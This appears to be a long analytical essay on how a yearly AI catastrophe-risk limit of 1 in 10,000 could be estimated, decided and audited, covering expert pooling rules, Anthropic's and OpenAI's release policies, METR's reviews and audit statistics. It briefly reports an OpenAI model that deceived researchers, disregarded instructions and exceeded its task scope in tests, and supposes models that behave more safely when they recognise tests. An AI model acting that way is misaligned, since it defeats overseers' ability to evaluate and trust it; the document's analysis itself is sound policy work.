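If an AI regulator adopted this procedure, it would get a distribution of possible risks instead of one number. It would still have to choose which feature of the distribution to compare with 1 in 10,000, just as nuclear regulators had to choose between the mean and the median of an accident rate. It also could not check whether the distribution was correct. The NRC acknowledges that no quantitative test can prove that a team has captured the right range, and that the study would be unnecessary if such a test existed.

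A limit of 1 in 10,000 also requires experts to think about very small probabilities, which many find difficult. In one of the NRC's pilot projects, some experts gave no estimate for events they considered very unlikely but not impossible. One comment about the numbers was "I had no idea what they actually meant". After training on small probabilities, the experts could explain their thinking, and their estimates became more consistent.

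The order of the questions matters too. People who start from a best guess tend not to move far enough away from it, so the NRC recommends asking for the highest and lowest plausible values first. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine that the true value turned out to be 10% or 15% beyond one of these limits. If the expert can think of a good explanation for this, they widen the range.

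### Five experts and three averages

Suppose five experts assess the yearly chance that a model contributes to the 1,000-death event. They answer 1 in 1,000,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 20,000, 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 100. A *pooling rule* is a formula that turns these answers into one probability. Besides the median and the ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, one could use the geometric mean, which for *n* probabilities is

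(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

| Pooling rule | Result | Within the limit of 1 in 10,000? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 1 in 20,000 | Yes |
| Geometric mean | About 1 in 13,000 | Yes |
| Arithmetic mean | About 1 in 470 | No, 21 times over |

The median is hard to manipulate. If the most worried expert changed their answer from 1 in 100 to 1 in 2, the median would stay the same. With an odd number of experts, a limit on the median is a majority vote, so the model passes if at least three of the five put the risk at or below 1 in 10,000. The drawback is that the model would still pass if the other two had found a serious flaw in the safeguards, however high their estimates were.

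The geometric mean treats errors as multiples, so being ten times too high counts as much as being ten times too low. That makes sense if all five experts are estimating the same physical chance and are equally likely to miss it in either direction. The geometric mean of the odds also gives the same result whether one pools the estimates before or after updating on shared evidence. Suppose all five experts learn of a warning sign and multiply their odds of disaster by ten. The geometric mean of their odds then rises tenfold too. With the arithmetic mean, the order makes a small difference here, since pooling after the update gives 1.95% and pooling before it gives 2.07%.

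Very low answers strongly affect the geometric mean. If the least worried expert said one in a trillion instead of one in a million, the mean would drop to about 1 in 210,000, and if they said zero, it would be zero. The geometric mean can also give inconsistent results when a danger has several parts. Suppose one expert puts the risk from misuse at 1 in 1,000 and from sabotage at 1 in 100,000, and another reverses the figures. The geometric mean for each part is 1 in 10,000, and the two add up to 1 in 5,000, but each expert believes the total is about 1 in 990. The arithmetic mean gives about 1 in 990 whether one pools the parts or the totals.

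The best argument for the arithmetic mean is that it can be a reasonable credence. If a regulator thinks one of the five experts knows the true chance of the disaster, but has no idea which, its credence should be the average of their answers. Lewis weighted the possible biases of a coin in the same way. One objection is that this gives a single alarmist a veto, since the 1 in 100 answer supplies about 95% of the total. But if there is a one-in-five chance that this expert is right, the risk is at least 1 in 500, and outvoting the expert doesn't reduce it. Someone who wants a lower figure has to argue that this expert deserves less than a fifth of the weight. In this example, even giving the expert no weight wouldn't lower the figure enough, because the other four answers average about 1 in 7,100.

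A regulator that prefers to use the geometric mean to estimate the physical chance of disaster should still allow for uncertainty in that estimate. If the five answers are independent guesses with lognormal errors, the true chance could easily be anywhere from about 1 in 300,000 to 1 in 600. Averaging over that uncertainty gives a probability of disaster of about 1 in 3,700, which is over the limit. The geometric mean may therefore be a good central estimate of the chance, but a limit on the probability of an actual disaster should be compared with something closer to the arithmetic mean.

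The NRC's 2024 guidance also quotes a warning from the US Environmental Protection Agency that combining experts' answers can misrepresent what they think. The guidance advises a project's organisers to get everyone to agree on how the answers will be combined. For a threshold, they would need this agreement before anyone gives an estimate. Otherwise, a company could look at the five answers before choosing to use the median.

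### From test scores to a risk figure

A longer calculation can hide the choice of pooling rule. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into steps and use expert judgement to connect those steps to a model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each step, they choose a relevant benchmark, order its tasks by difficulty and select about five. They then ask experts how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at that step if it had a model that could reliably solve a particular one of these tasks but no harder ones.

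The experts' answers form a curve that maps test scores to probabilities. If the experts say 5% for one task and 15% for the next harder one, a model that scores halfway between the two tasks gets an estimate of about 10%. Researchers can then estimate the risk from a new model by running the test, without asking the experts again.

Murray and colleagues use a variant of Delphi, the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts make private estimates, discuss them as a group and revise them. They also say how confident they are that the true value lies within the range they give. A single risk model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work.

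The computer simulation pools the experts' estimates. In each run, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the risk. Because it picks each expert equally often, the average over thousands of runs is an equal-weight arithmetic mean of the experts' overall estimates. One very worried expert can therefore raise the result a lot, as in the example of the five experts.

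Using the same expert's estimates for the whole calculation affects the result. Suppose an attack has two steps. One expert thinks each has a 1 in 10 chance of success, and the other thinks each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Their overall estimates are 1 in 100 and 1 in a million, which average about 1 in 200. Averaging their estimates for each step before multiplying gives about 1 in 390, because it ignores the fact that the expert with the higher estimate for one step also has the higher estimate for the other.

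Murray and colleagues checked part of their method by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities they asked a cybersecurity expert to review. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that experts can recognise bad numbers in a field with many past attacks to learn from, but it's weaker evidence that they could do so for AI-assisted mass murder. When a language model was used in place of the experts, its estimates closely matched those of one of two human groups, which suggests that the two groups differed from each other.

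They expect their method to underestimate risk where a few extreme events do most of the harm, because they ask about uncertainty in the average rather than the full range of outcomes. They recommend modelling such events separately, and an event that kills over 1,000 people is probably one of them.

### Eight weeks of argument

If experts disagreed only because they hadn't heard one another's arguments, discussion would bring their estimates closer and the pooling rule would matter less. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 people who were sceptical about the danger from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, both groups read background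 material, debated online and by video, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Even this small change was not all due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun paying to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

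Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the final figures are about 1 in 64,000 a year for the sceptics and 1 in 350 for the concerned group. If the limit of 1 in 10,000 applied to existential catastrophe from all AI, the sceptics' figure would be well within it, while the concerned group's would be nearly 30 times the limit.

The two sides understood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. They also didn't expect events to settle their disagreement soon. One of the best questions they found for narrowing it was whether evaluators would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could survive on their own and resist attempts to shut them down. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair from opposite sides.

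The sceptics and the concerned participants agreed much more about the distant future. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant gave 40%. Their disagreement was therefore partly about how soon AI would become dangerous, which is the part that matters for a threshold that applies to a single year.

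The project had only 22 participants, and the organisers chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how common such disagreement is. But the larger 2022 tournament had a similar result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

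Researchers in other fields change their minds somewhat more often after working with their opponents. In the survey *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of answers were that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. However, the collaborators often ran new experiments, which nobody can do for a catastrophe.

A theorem by Robert Aumann does not rule out this kind of lasting disagreement, because it assumes that people start with the same prior beliefs. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that, under this assumption, rational people must have the same final probabilities if those probabilities are common knowledge, but it notes that the assumption is problematic. The sceptics and the concerned group had quite different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually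 changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of how often the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of less intelligent animals.

### Can insurers supply the number?

Insurance prices can also combine many people's opinions, without a panel. If competing insurers charged $1 for $10,000 of cover against the disaster, the market's estimate of the risk would in effect be about 1 in 10,000. Anyone who thought this estimate was wrong could expect to profit by trading on it.

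Real prices are less informative. Insurers also charge for their costs, their profit and the capital they must hold for a huge claim, so an insurer that believed the risk was 1 in 10,000 might charge $5. Prices also mostly reflect the views of those with the most money to commit, who may not know the most about AI.

For AI, there may be no insurance price from which to infer a probability. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers pulling back from AI because they lack data on how often losses happen and how large they are. An insurer that refuses to sell a policy may have no estimate of the risk, so its refusal doesn't mean that it thinks the risk is above 1 in 10,000.

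Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, want the US government to run an exercise for AI catastrophes like the one it runs for terrorist attacks, partly because imagining catastrophes in detail would suggest ways to prevent them. Every year, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers in its terrorism insurance programme to estimate what it would cost. All but the smallest must answer. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time.

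This would help with only the severity half of a risk threshold, because the Treasury asks insurers how much they would lose *if* the attack happened, not how likely it is. Hundreds of insurers could agree that an AI-assisted attack would cost $50 billion and still disagree about its probability as much as the five experts do. It is also hard to infer the probability from the premiums that insurers charge for terrorism cover, because the government pays most of the losses above a certain level.

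AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn extra interest but lose money if a specified disaster happens. The extra interest would be a price for the risk. At a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the fair amount is only $100 a year on a $1 million bond, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements in interest rates. Under the proposal, the interest each developer pays could also depend on an independent index of its safety practices. To that extent, the price would reflect the judgement of whoever compiled the index, which brings back the problem of choosing experts.

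### Who counts as an expert?

Saeri and colleagues required experts to have at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research. People could nominate themselves, and the researchers and their colleagues invited 826 experts, of whom only 163 completed the survey. The researchers accept that people who respond to such surveys may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do. But a company that picked its own panel could easily get an estimate that is too low. In the five-expert example, replacing the two most worried members with two who say 1 in a million would lower the arithmetic mean from 1 in 470 to about 1 in 79,000.

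Choosing people by their forecasting record would be fairer, but as the 2022 tournament showed, accuracy on short-term questions has so far been little help in judging who is right about long-term catastrophes.

Even a large panel that agrees can be wrong, because experts read the same papers and share assumptions. If all their errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of *r*, averaging *n* experts is only as accurate as averaging

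n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a panel of 272 is worth about two independent experts. Delphi rounds can increase the correlation, since experts who see the group's answers may move towards the middle without having learned anything about the risk. Agreement is better evidence when the experts reached it by different routes, for example if one group studied the model's capabilities and another studied past terrorist plots.

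### When the panel can't agree

A threshold can apply without a consensus, but only if the rule specifies what happens when experts disagree. Three of the five experts think the model is within the limit and two think it isn't. If a company may release a model only when the panel agrees it is within the limit, the company can't release this one. If a regulator may block a model only when the panel agrees it is over the limit, the company can release it. Experts might still disagree after years of discussion, so a rule that depends on their agreement would in practice block either every contested model or none.

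A pooling rule avoids deadlock because it always produces a number. A regulator could instead require, say, four-fifths of the panel to put the risk below 1 in 10,000. Either rule would work, as long as the regulator fixed the panel and the formula in advance.

But neither rule explains what the experts are estimating. If "the risk" meant the panel's consensus, the experts would be predicting their own answer, and no real panel understands the question that way. Saeri and colleagues asked how much harm AI would do by 2030, and earthquake experts estimate how often the ground will shake. Their answers are credences about events or estimates of physical rates.

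A law can still make a panel's figure decisive, as it does a jury's verdict. The verdict determines whether the defendant goes to prison, but the jurors have to consider whether the defendant committed the crime, not what their verdict will be.

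## Who has to be convinced under each reading?

A company that wants to release a model under the limit of 1 in 10,000 a year has to convince somebody that the model meets it. If the limit applies to a credence, the company has to convince whoever it has appointed to decide. If the limit applies to a consensus estimate, the company has to convince a panel, and if it applies to an evidential probability, a reasonable outsider who has seen the evidence. If the limit applies to a physical chance, nobody's agreement makes the model compliant, so the rule has to specify whose findings count and what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Under the companies' own frameworks, executives decide and outside reviewers advise them.

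### One person, a panel or an outsider

On the credence reading, colleagues who disagree with the decision-maker can try to persuade them, but their estimates have no other effect. A company can make the rule stricter by requiring several people to approve. Suppose three executives put a model's yearly risk at 1 in 50,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 4,000. The model passes if a majority is enough but fails if all three must be satisfied, because then even the highest estimate has to be within the limit.

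When a panel estimates the risk, the pooling rule determines which experts the company has to convince. The five experts in the earlier example gave estimates from 1 in a million to 1 in 100. If the rule uses the median, the company doesn't have to convince anyone else, because three of the estimates are already within the limit. If it uses the arithmetic mean, the company has to persuade both of the most worried experts, since either one's estimate would keep the average above the limit even if the other's dropped to zero.

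On the evidential reading, the company has to convince an imaginary reasonable outsider who has nothing to gain from the release, and it can't do that by reporting how confident its staff are. But reasonable people can start from different priors, so the same evidence might justify risk estimates anywhere from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 2,000. If the rule requires only that a reasonable outsider *could* put the risk below 1 in 10,000, the model passes and the company gets the benefit of the doubt. If it requires that every reasonable outsider *would*, the model fails and the public gets the benefit of the doubt.

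On the physical reading, a regulator can't look up the chance, so it would have to act on someone's finding about it. The rule would need to specify who makes the finding, what evidence they may use, and whether the model may go ahead if they can't tell. The chance is so hard to measure that the last of these would probably decide most cases.

### Who decides at Anthropic and OpenAI

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's experts draft a risk report every three to six months and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and what to develop or release. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold the company to its public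 mission.

This is close to a threshold on the credence of two designated people. The wording is slightly more demanding, since an executive could feel sure that a model was safe and still find the assessment of it poor. But the same two people judge whether the assessment is poor, and the officer also interprets the policy. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, so the two can't easily ignore an inconvenient result without others noticing.

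The board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic has found that the absolute risk is high and marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. More people therefore have to be convinced when the models look less safe. But this extra check depends on how Anthropic describes its own argument, because nobody else has to agree if the chief executive and the officer conclude that the absolute risk is low.

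Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if it both concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and redacts important parts of the public report. The Trust can request a review at other times, but had not done so when Mowshowitz wrote about the August 2026 report. Anthropic wants reviewers' judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, but a negative review would not stop a release.

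OpenAI's leaders also make the final decision. In September 2026, they decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, the company confirmed (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and expected its successor to be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, the successor disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a *Wall Street Journal* report.

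Those who wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra had to meet a standard, and they failed. Nobody had to prove that the model would cause a disaster. This is some evidence that companies won't always find a way to justify a release. But OpenAI chose the standard and judged the result, and outsiders can't tell which of its other models a stricter judge would have stopped. The tests also measured how the model behaved, so the decision doesn't show what probability of 1,000 deaths OpenAI would accept.

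### Rejecting the argument but sharing the estimate

An outsider who checks a developer's argument may not be convinced by it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded in May that it did not adequately support this claim.

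Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative, and it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

METR agreed that the risk was very low because of evidence that had emerged since the release of Opus 4.6. Its own tests indicated that the model couldn't do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. On the report's evidence alone, METR would "likely disagree" with the rating. It still found the report's support for the rating inadequate in an updated review that anticipated changes Anthropic planned to make.

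So a reviewer can consistently reject an argument and share its conclusion. Suppose a rule had required the risk to be "very low". Whether METR's verdict would show that Anthropic had broken the rule depends on what had to be very low:

| What has to be "very low" | Does METR's verdict show a breach? |
| --- | --- |
| The credence of Anthropic's decision-makers | No |
| A consensus estimate from Anthropic and METR | No, because they agree on the rating |
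| The physical chance | No, and METR's agreement is some evidence of compliance |
| The probability that all the evidence justified by May | No |
| The probability that the February report's evidence justified | Probably yes |

The last version is the only one under which a company fails to comply by submitting a weak report, because it treats what the company submitted as all the available evidence. That may seem harsh on a company whose model is safe, but the penalty can be as mild as a delay until the company submits a better argument.

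It also makes sense to judge the report without later evidence, because a threshold has to apply before release. The lack of reports that Opus 4.6 had automated a field was informative only because people were already using the model. Suppose the evidence before a release justifies a probability of 1 in 3,000, and three uneventful months bring this down to 1 in 30,000. The company released a model that was over the limit on the evidence it had at the time, even though it is now well under. On the physical reading, the model may have been safe all along, but the company had no good grounds for thinking so and might be less lucky with its next model.

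Anthropic's recommendations for the industry require a "strong argument". A weak report would also fail a rule like that, whichever kind of probability the argument was about. But METR's verdict doesn't put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, because those recommendations aren't binding and the chief executive and the officer decide whether an assessment is adequate.

METR's other reviews were similar. In March, METR accepted that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible", but found several of the supporting claims weak (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In October, it reviewed the August report's section on misalignment. Mowshowitz summarised that review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk was low (*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been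 low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

The two sides seem to have disagreed very little about the evidence on that threshold. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report described AI as speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

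When estimates are this close to the threshold, the wording of a rule can decide the outcome. If a threshold counts as crossed once it is *plausible* that a company has crossed it, both Anthropic's private report and METR's review would count as finding that Anthropic had done so. But under Anthropic's policy, the threshold for automated research is met only "if we determine" that a model could replace all the company's researchers at competitive cost or that AI has dramatically accelerated progress. The policy requires outside review only after such a determination, so Anthropic has to be convinced before it has to consult anyone else.

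### What the outsider is allowed to see

A reasonable outsider can be convinced only by evidence they can see, and METR's access has varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions. Still, a favourable review is less reassuring if the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

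On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff company hardware, a workspace, and almost the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026).

Anthropic can still redact confidential information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. As Brinsa reports, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that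 the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

In this situation, METR can be convinced by the evidence but still has to convince everyone else. Most of its team, though not all, thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but the team would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. A rule that made METR's approval decisive would therefore also have to specify how METR settles disagreements among its staff.

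Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to restrain it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably bar METR from auditing Anthropic, and adds that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The point about authority is right for Anthropic's policy, which doesn't let METR stop a release. The objection about independence matters less when METR can publish its reasons, since anyone can judge whether a small survey shows much about catastrophic risk, whoever raises the complaint. But when Anthropic redacts the decisive evidence, readers have to trust METR, and its ties to Anthropic become a good reason to hesitate.

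Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that outside verification is being planned before the science can support it. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make standard claims that a reviewer could confirm or refute. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on "opaque judgment". This is especially a problem for the evidential reading, because reasonable reviewers with full access might still not know what the evidence justifies.

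### When nobody can prove anything

When the evidence is inconclusive, the outcome usually depends on who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's previous policy placed that burden on the company. Nathan Calvin of Encode complains that the current version abandons Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't provide enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility, in an exchange that Mowshowitz describes.

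Under the current policy, the burden of proof depends partly on other companies. If Anthropic has a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development or release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It has made other commitments for when it can be confident that competitors are taking similar care. Outside these cases, doubt about a model's safety does not by itself oblige Anthropic to wait. The same evidence about a model could therefore lead to a delay in one year and a release in another, because a competitor had caught up.

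In a dispute between a developer and a regulator, the burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. If the regulator must prove that a model is over the limit, the developer can make that harder by skipping a worrying test. If the burden is on the developer, skipping the test makes it harder for the developer to prove that the model is under the limit. This is a strong reason to put the burden on the developer, which can run the tests most easily.

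The drawback is that developers can prove little about the number and skill of would-be attackers, so a developer required to remove all doubt about them could never release anything. A regulator could instead supply its own estimate of the number of attackers, perhaps from secret intelligence. The developer would then have to prove only that its model and safeguards would keep the risk below the limit, given that estimate.

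### Should developers, regulators or the public choose?

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of experts on who should set thresholds for AI. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. Many came from a network of policy specialists in government, business, universities and civil society, and the others were AI researchers. Participants generally agreed that several groups should set thresholds together, rather than AI companies or governments alone. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce.

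Participants also saw conflicts of interest as a problem, because companies might underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, to stay below a limit. They did not agree on how to justify a particular threshold. Schuett and colleagues warn that they never asked participants whether thresholds were appropriate, and so may have implied that they were desirable. The results are therefore stronger evidence that experts distrust leaving the choice to one party than that any particular arrangement would work.

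The best argument for leaving the choice to developers is that they have most of the evidence. They know how they trained a model, and they see it used inside the company long before anyone else. Even METR, which had unusually good access, neither asked for nor received the chance to try Anthropic's unreleased models for its November assessment. A regulator with less information could block safe models and approve dangerous ones.

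This is a good reason to have developers estimate the risk, but a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk is acceptable, since no test result can show whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is worth taking. The people who might die have at least as good a claim as the company to decide that.

Developers also have the wrong incentives, even if they are honest and know everything there is to know. Suppose a model may have a flaw that would give it a 1 in 100 chance of contributing to the 1,000-death event this year. At $10 million per death, the expected harm from releasing a flawed model is

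1/100 × 1,000 × $10 million = $100 million.

Suppose also that the company can remove any such flaw by spending a month on better safeguards, which would cost it $10 million. For society as a whole, the delay is worth it if the probability of a flaw is above 10%. But if lawsuits and lost customers would make the company pay for only a fifth of the harm, the company gains from the delay only if the probability is above 50%. If everyone agrees that the probability is 30%, the company will want to release the model and the public will want it to wait.

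Regulators may lack technical staff, act too slowly or block a model for political ends. The public is also badly placed to estimate the probability of a rare disaster, especially when companies have redacted the evidence. It would be sensible for elected officials to choose the limit and decide who bears the burden of proof, for the developer to make the case that its model is within the limit, and for an independent body with full access to judge that case. This arrangement suits an evidential threshold well, because the independent body can stand in for the reasonable outsider. But that body would need the power to refuse approval, which METR does not have at Anthropic.

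## How can an auditor check compliance under each reading?

An auditor can check a consensus estimate almost completely by reviewing the panel's records and redoing the calculation. A credence is harder to check, because the auditor has to find out what somebody believed. If the limit applies to a physical chance, the auditor can check measured failure rates, but not the judgements that turn them into a yearly chance of 1,000 deaths. Waiting to see whether a disaster happens hardly helps under any reading, because events with a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year are too rare to leave a useful record. Where current state laws and company policies provide for auditors, they mostly have them check whether a company followed its procedures.

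### Checking a credence

The auditor needs to know what the assessor believed before the release, so the most useful record is a dated estimate that nobody can change later. The assessor could write down a figure, with the evidence and reasons for it, and give the auditor a sealed copy before the company decides whether to release. An estimate written after the decision could be biased, because everyone involved would know which figure supports it.

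A company could get around this by consulting ten people and depositing only the lowest estimate. The auditor should therefore ask for a list of everyone the company consulted and interview some of them in private. If the company replaced a worried assessor a month before a release, the auditor should also ask why, since the new assessor may sincerely believe the low figure.

Next, the auditor compares the estimate with what the assessor wrote elsewhere. If the assessor put the risk at 1 in 500 in a private message, that is hard to reconcile with a sealed estimate of 1 in 20,000. But people exaggerate in messages, and staff who know that auditors will read their messages may start discussing risk only in person.

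A company's spending can also indicate how large it believes a risk is. Suppose a company values preventing 1,000 deaths at $10 billion, and its assessor puts a model's remaining risk of causing that many deaths at 1 in 20,000 a year. Removing that risk is worth $500,000 a year. If the company willingly pays $20 million a year for a further safeguard whose only effect is to reduce that risk, it is acting as if the risk were at least 1 in 500. But it may only want to reassure its customers, so the spending is a good reason for an auditor to ask questions but doesn't establish a breach. Treating it as proof of a hidden high estimate would also give companies a reason to spend less on safety.

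The auditor can also test the assessor's calibration on related events whose outcomes will soon be known, such as whether outsiders will find a way past a safeguard within 90 days. If an assessor gives a 5% probability to each of 200 such events, about ten should happen. If 30 happen, the assessor's figures are almost certainly too low. The auditor should choose the questions, because a company could pad the list with things that obviously won't happen. Even a good score is weak support for an estimate of 1 in 10,000, since someone can be right about 5% risks without being able to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000.

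These checks test whether the company sincerely believed the figure it reported. If the rule limits an evidential probability, the auditor also has to check whether the evidence justified that figure. For example, the auditor can give the company's evidence to a second team without showing them the company's estimate. If the second team arrives at 1 in 2,000 and the company had 1 in 50,000, the two can compare their reasoning step by step to find where they disagree.

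The easiest way to game an evidential threshold is to leave evidence out. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the company's evidence file with its test logs, computing bills and warnings from employees. For example, if the bills show that the company ran an evaluation for three days, the file should include some results from it.

### Checking a consensus estimate

For a panel, the auditor needs the names and financial ties of everyone the company invited, including those who declined. The auditor also needs the exact questions, the evidence the experts received, every expert's answers from every round, and proof that the company fixed the pooling rule before it saw any answers. With these records, anyone can recompute the result.

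The choice of experts is the main weakness. Suppose 30 experts in a qualified pool of 60 put a model's risk above the limit. A panel of five drawn at random would have about a 1 in 38 chance of including none of those 30, so a company that hand-picked a panel without any of them should have to explain how it chose. It would be safer for the regulator to keep the pool and draw the names.

The auditor can also remove one expert at a time and see whether the result changes. In the earlier example, five experts gave estimates from 1 in a million to 1 in 100, with a median of 1 in 20,000, which is within the limit. Without the expert who gave the lowest estimate, the median is halfway between the middle two of the remaining four, or about 1 in 3,600, and the model fails. The auditor should then find out why the company invited that expert, whose estimate may still be right.

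A company could also run two panels and report only one, or discard an awkward answer by claiming the expert misunderstood the question. Keeping dissenting answers on file makes this harder. It also preserves warnings that a pooled figure alone would hide. If one expert wrote that a safeguard would fail against requests in several languages, and six months later it did, the auditor knows whose reasoning to take more seriously next time.

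The reading that is easiest to audit gives the public the least assurance about the world, because every expert could be wrong even if the records are perfect.

### Checking a physical chance

The auditor starts with the sampling plan, which the company should deposit before testing. The plan should specify the model version, the pool of requests and how testers draw from it, the number of trials, the rule for grading answers, and when testing stops.

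Without a fixed plan, a company can repeat a test until it passes. A model that gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 requests has only about a 5% chance of giving none in 30,000 trials. But if the company draws a new sample after each failure, it has about a 40% chance of at least one clean result in ten attempts. The auditor therefore needs the logs of every run, including abandoned ones.

Outsiders should then repeat a smaller version of the test with requests the company has never seen. Suppose the company claims a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, and the outsiders find three failures in 3,000 trials. If the claim were true, they would find three or more failures only about 0.4% of the time. Either the company's requests were too easy, the company had trained the model to pass them, or the two groups graded answers differently. The auditor can check for a difference in grading by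 mixing in answers known to be dangerous and seeing whether the graders catch them.

The test must also represent real use. If a review of a million randomly chosen conversations finds 400 dangerous answers, the rate in use is about 1 in 2,500, four times the claimed limit of 1 in 10,000, even if the model passed every test. This could happen if the model recognises tests and answers more safely during them.

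The auditor cannot measure the number and skill of attackers, and can only check whether the evidence supports the company's figures for them. This is the same audit as for an evidential probability.

### What 100 quiet model-years show

It is tempting to skip all this and see whether anyone dies. Suppose regulators have followed 25 models for four years each, or 100 model-years, and that each model's risk is independent of the others'. If the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000, the probability of no catastrophe in that time is

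(1 − 1/10,000)^100, or about 0.99.

If the yearly risk is 1 in 100, the probability of 100 years without an event is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. Such a record therefore favours the lower figure by only 2.7 to 1.

| Record | Probability if the yearly risk is 1 in 10,000 | Probability if it is 1 in 100 | Which figure the record favours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No catastrophe in 100 model-years | 0.99 | 0.37 | The lower, by 2.7 to 1 |
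| A catastrophe in one given model-year | 0.0001 | 0.01 | The higher, by 100 to 1 |
| Exactly one catastrophe in 100 model-years | 0.0099 | 0.37 | The higher, by 37 to 1 |

A model at 1 in 100 is 100 times over the limit, and a model at 1 in 1,000 is ten times over. The same incident-free record favours the lower figure by only 1.1 to 1, so it barely helps an auditor tell the two apart.

One catastrophe is much stronger evidence, and it would take about 460 model-years without one to offset it. But it doesn't prove that the company's estimate was wrong. If 1,000 models each ran for ten years at exactly the limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, regulators should expect about one catastrophe, and the company responsible would have reported the right figure.

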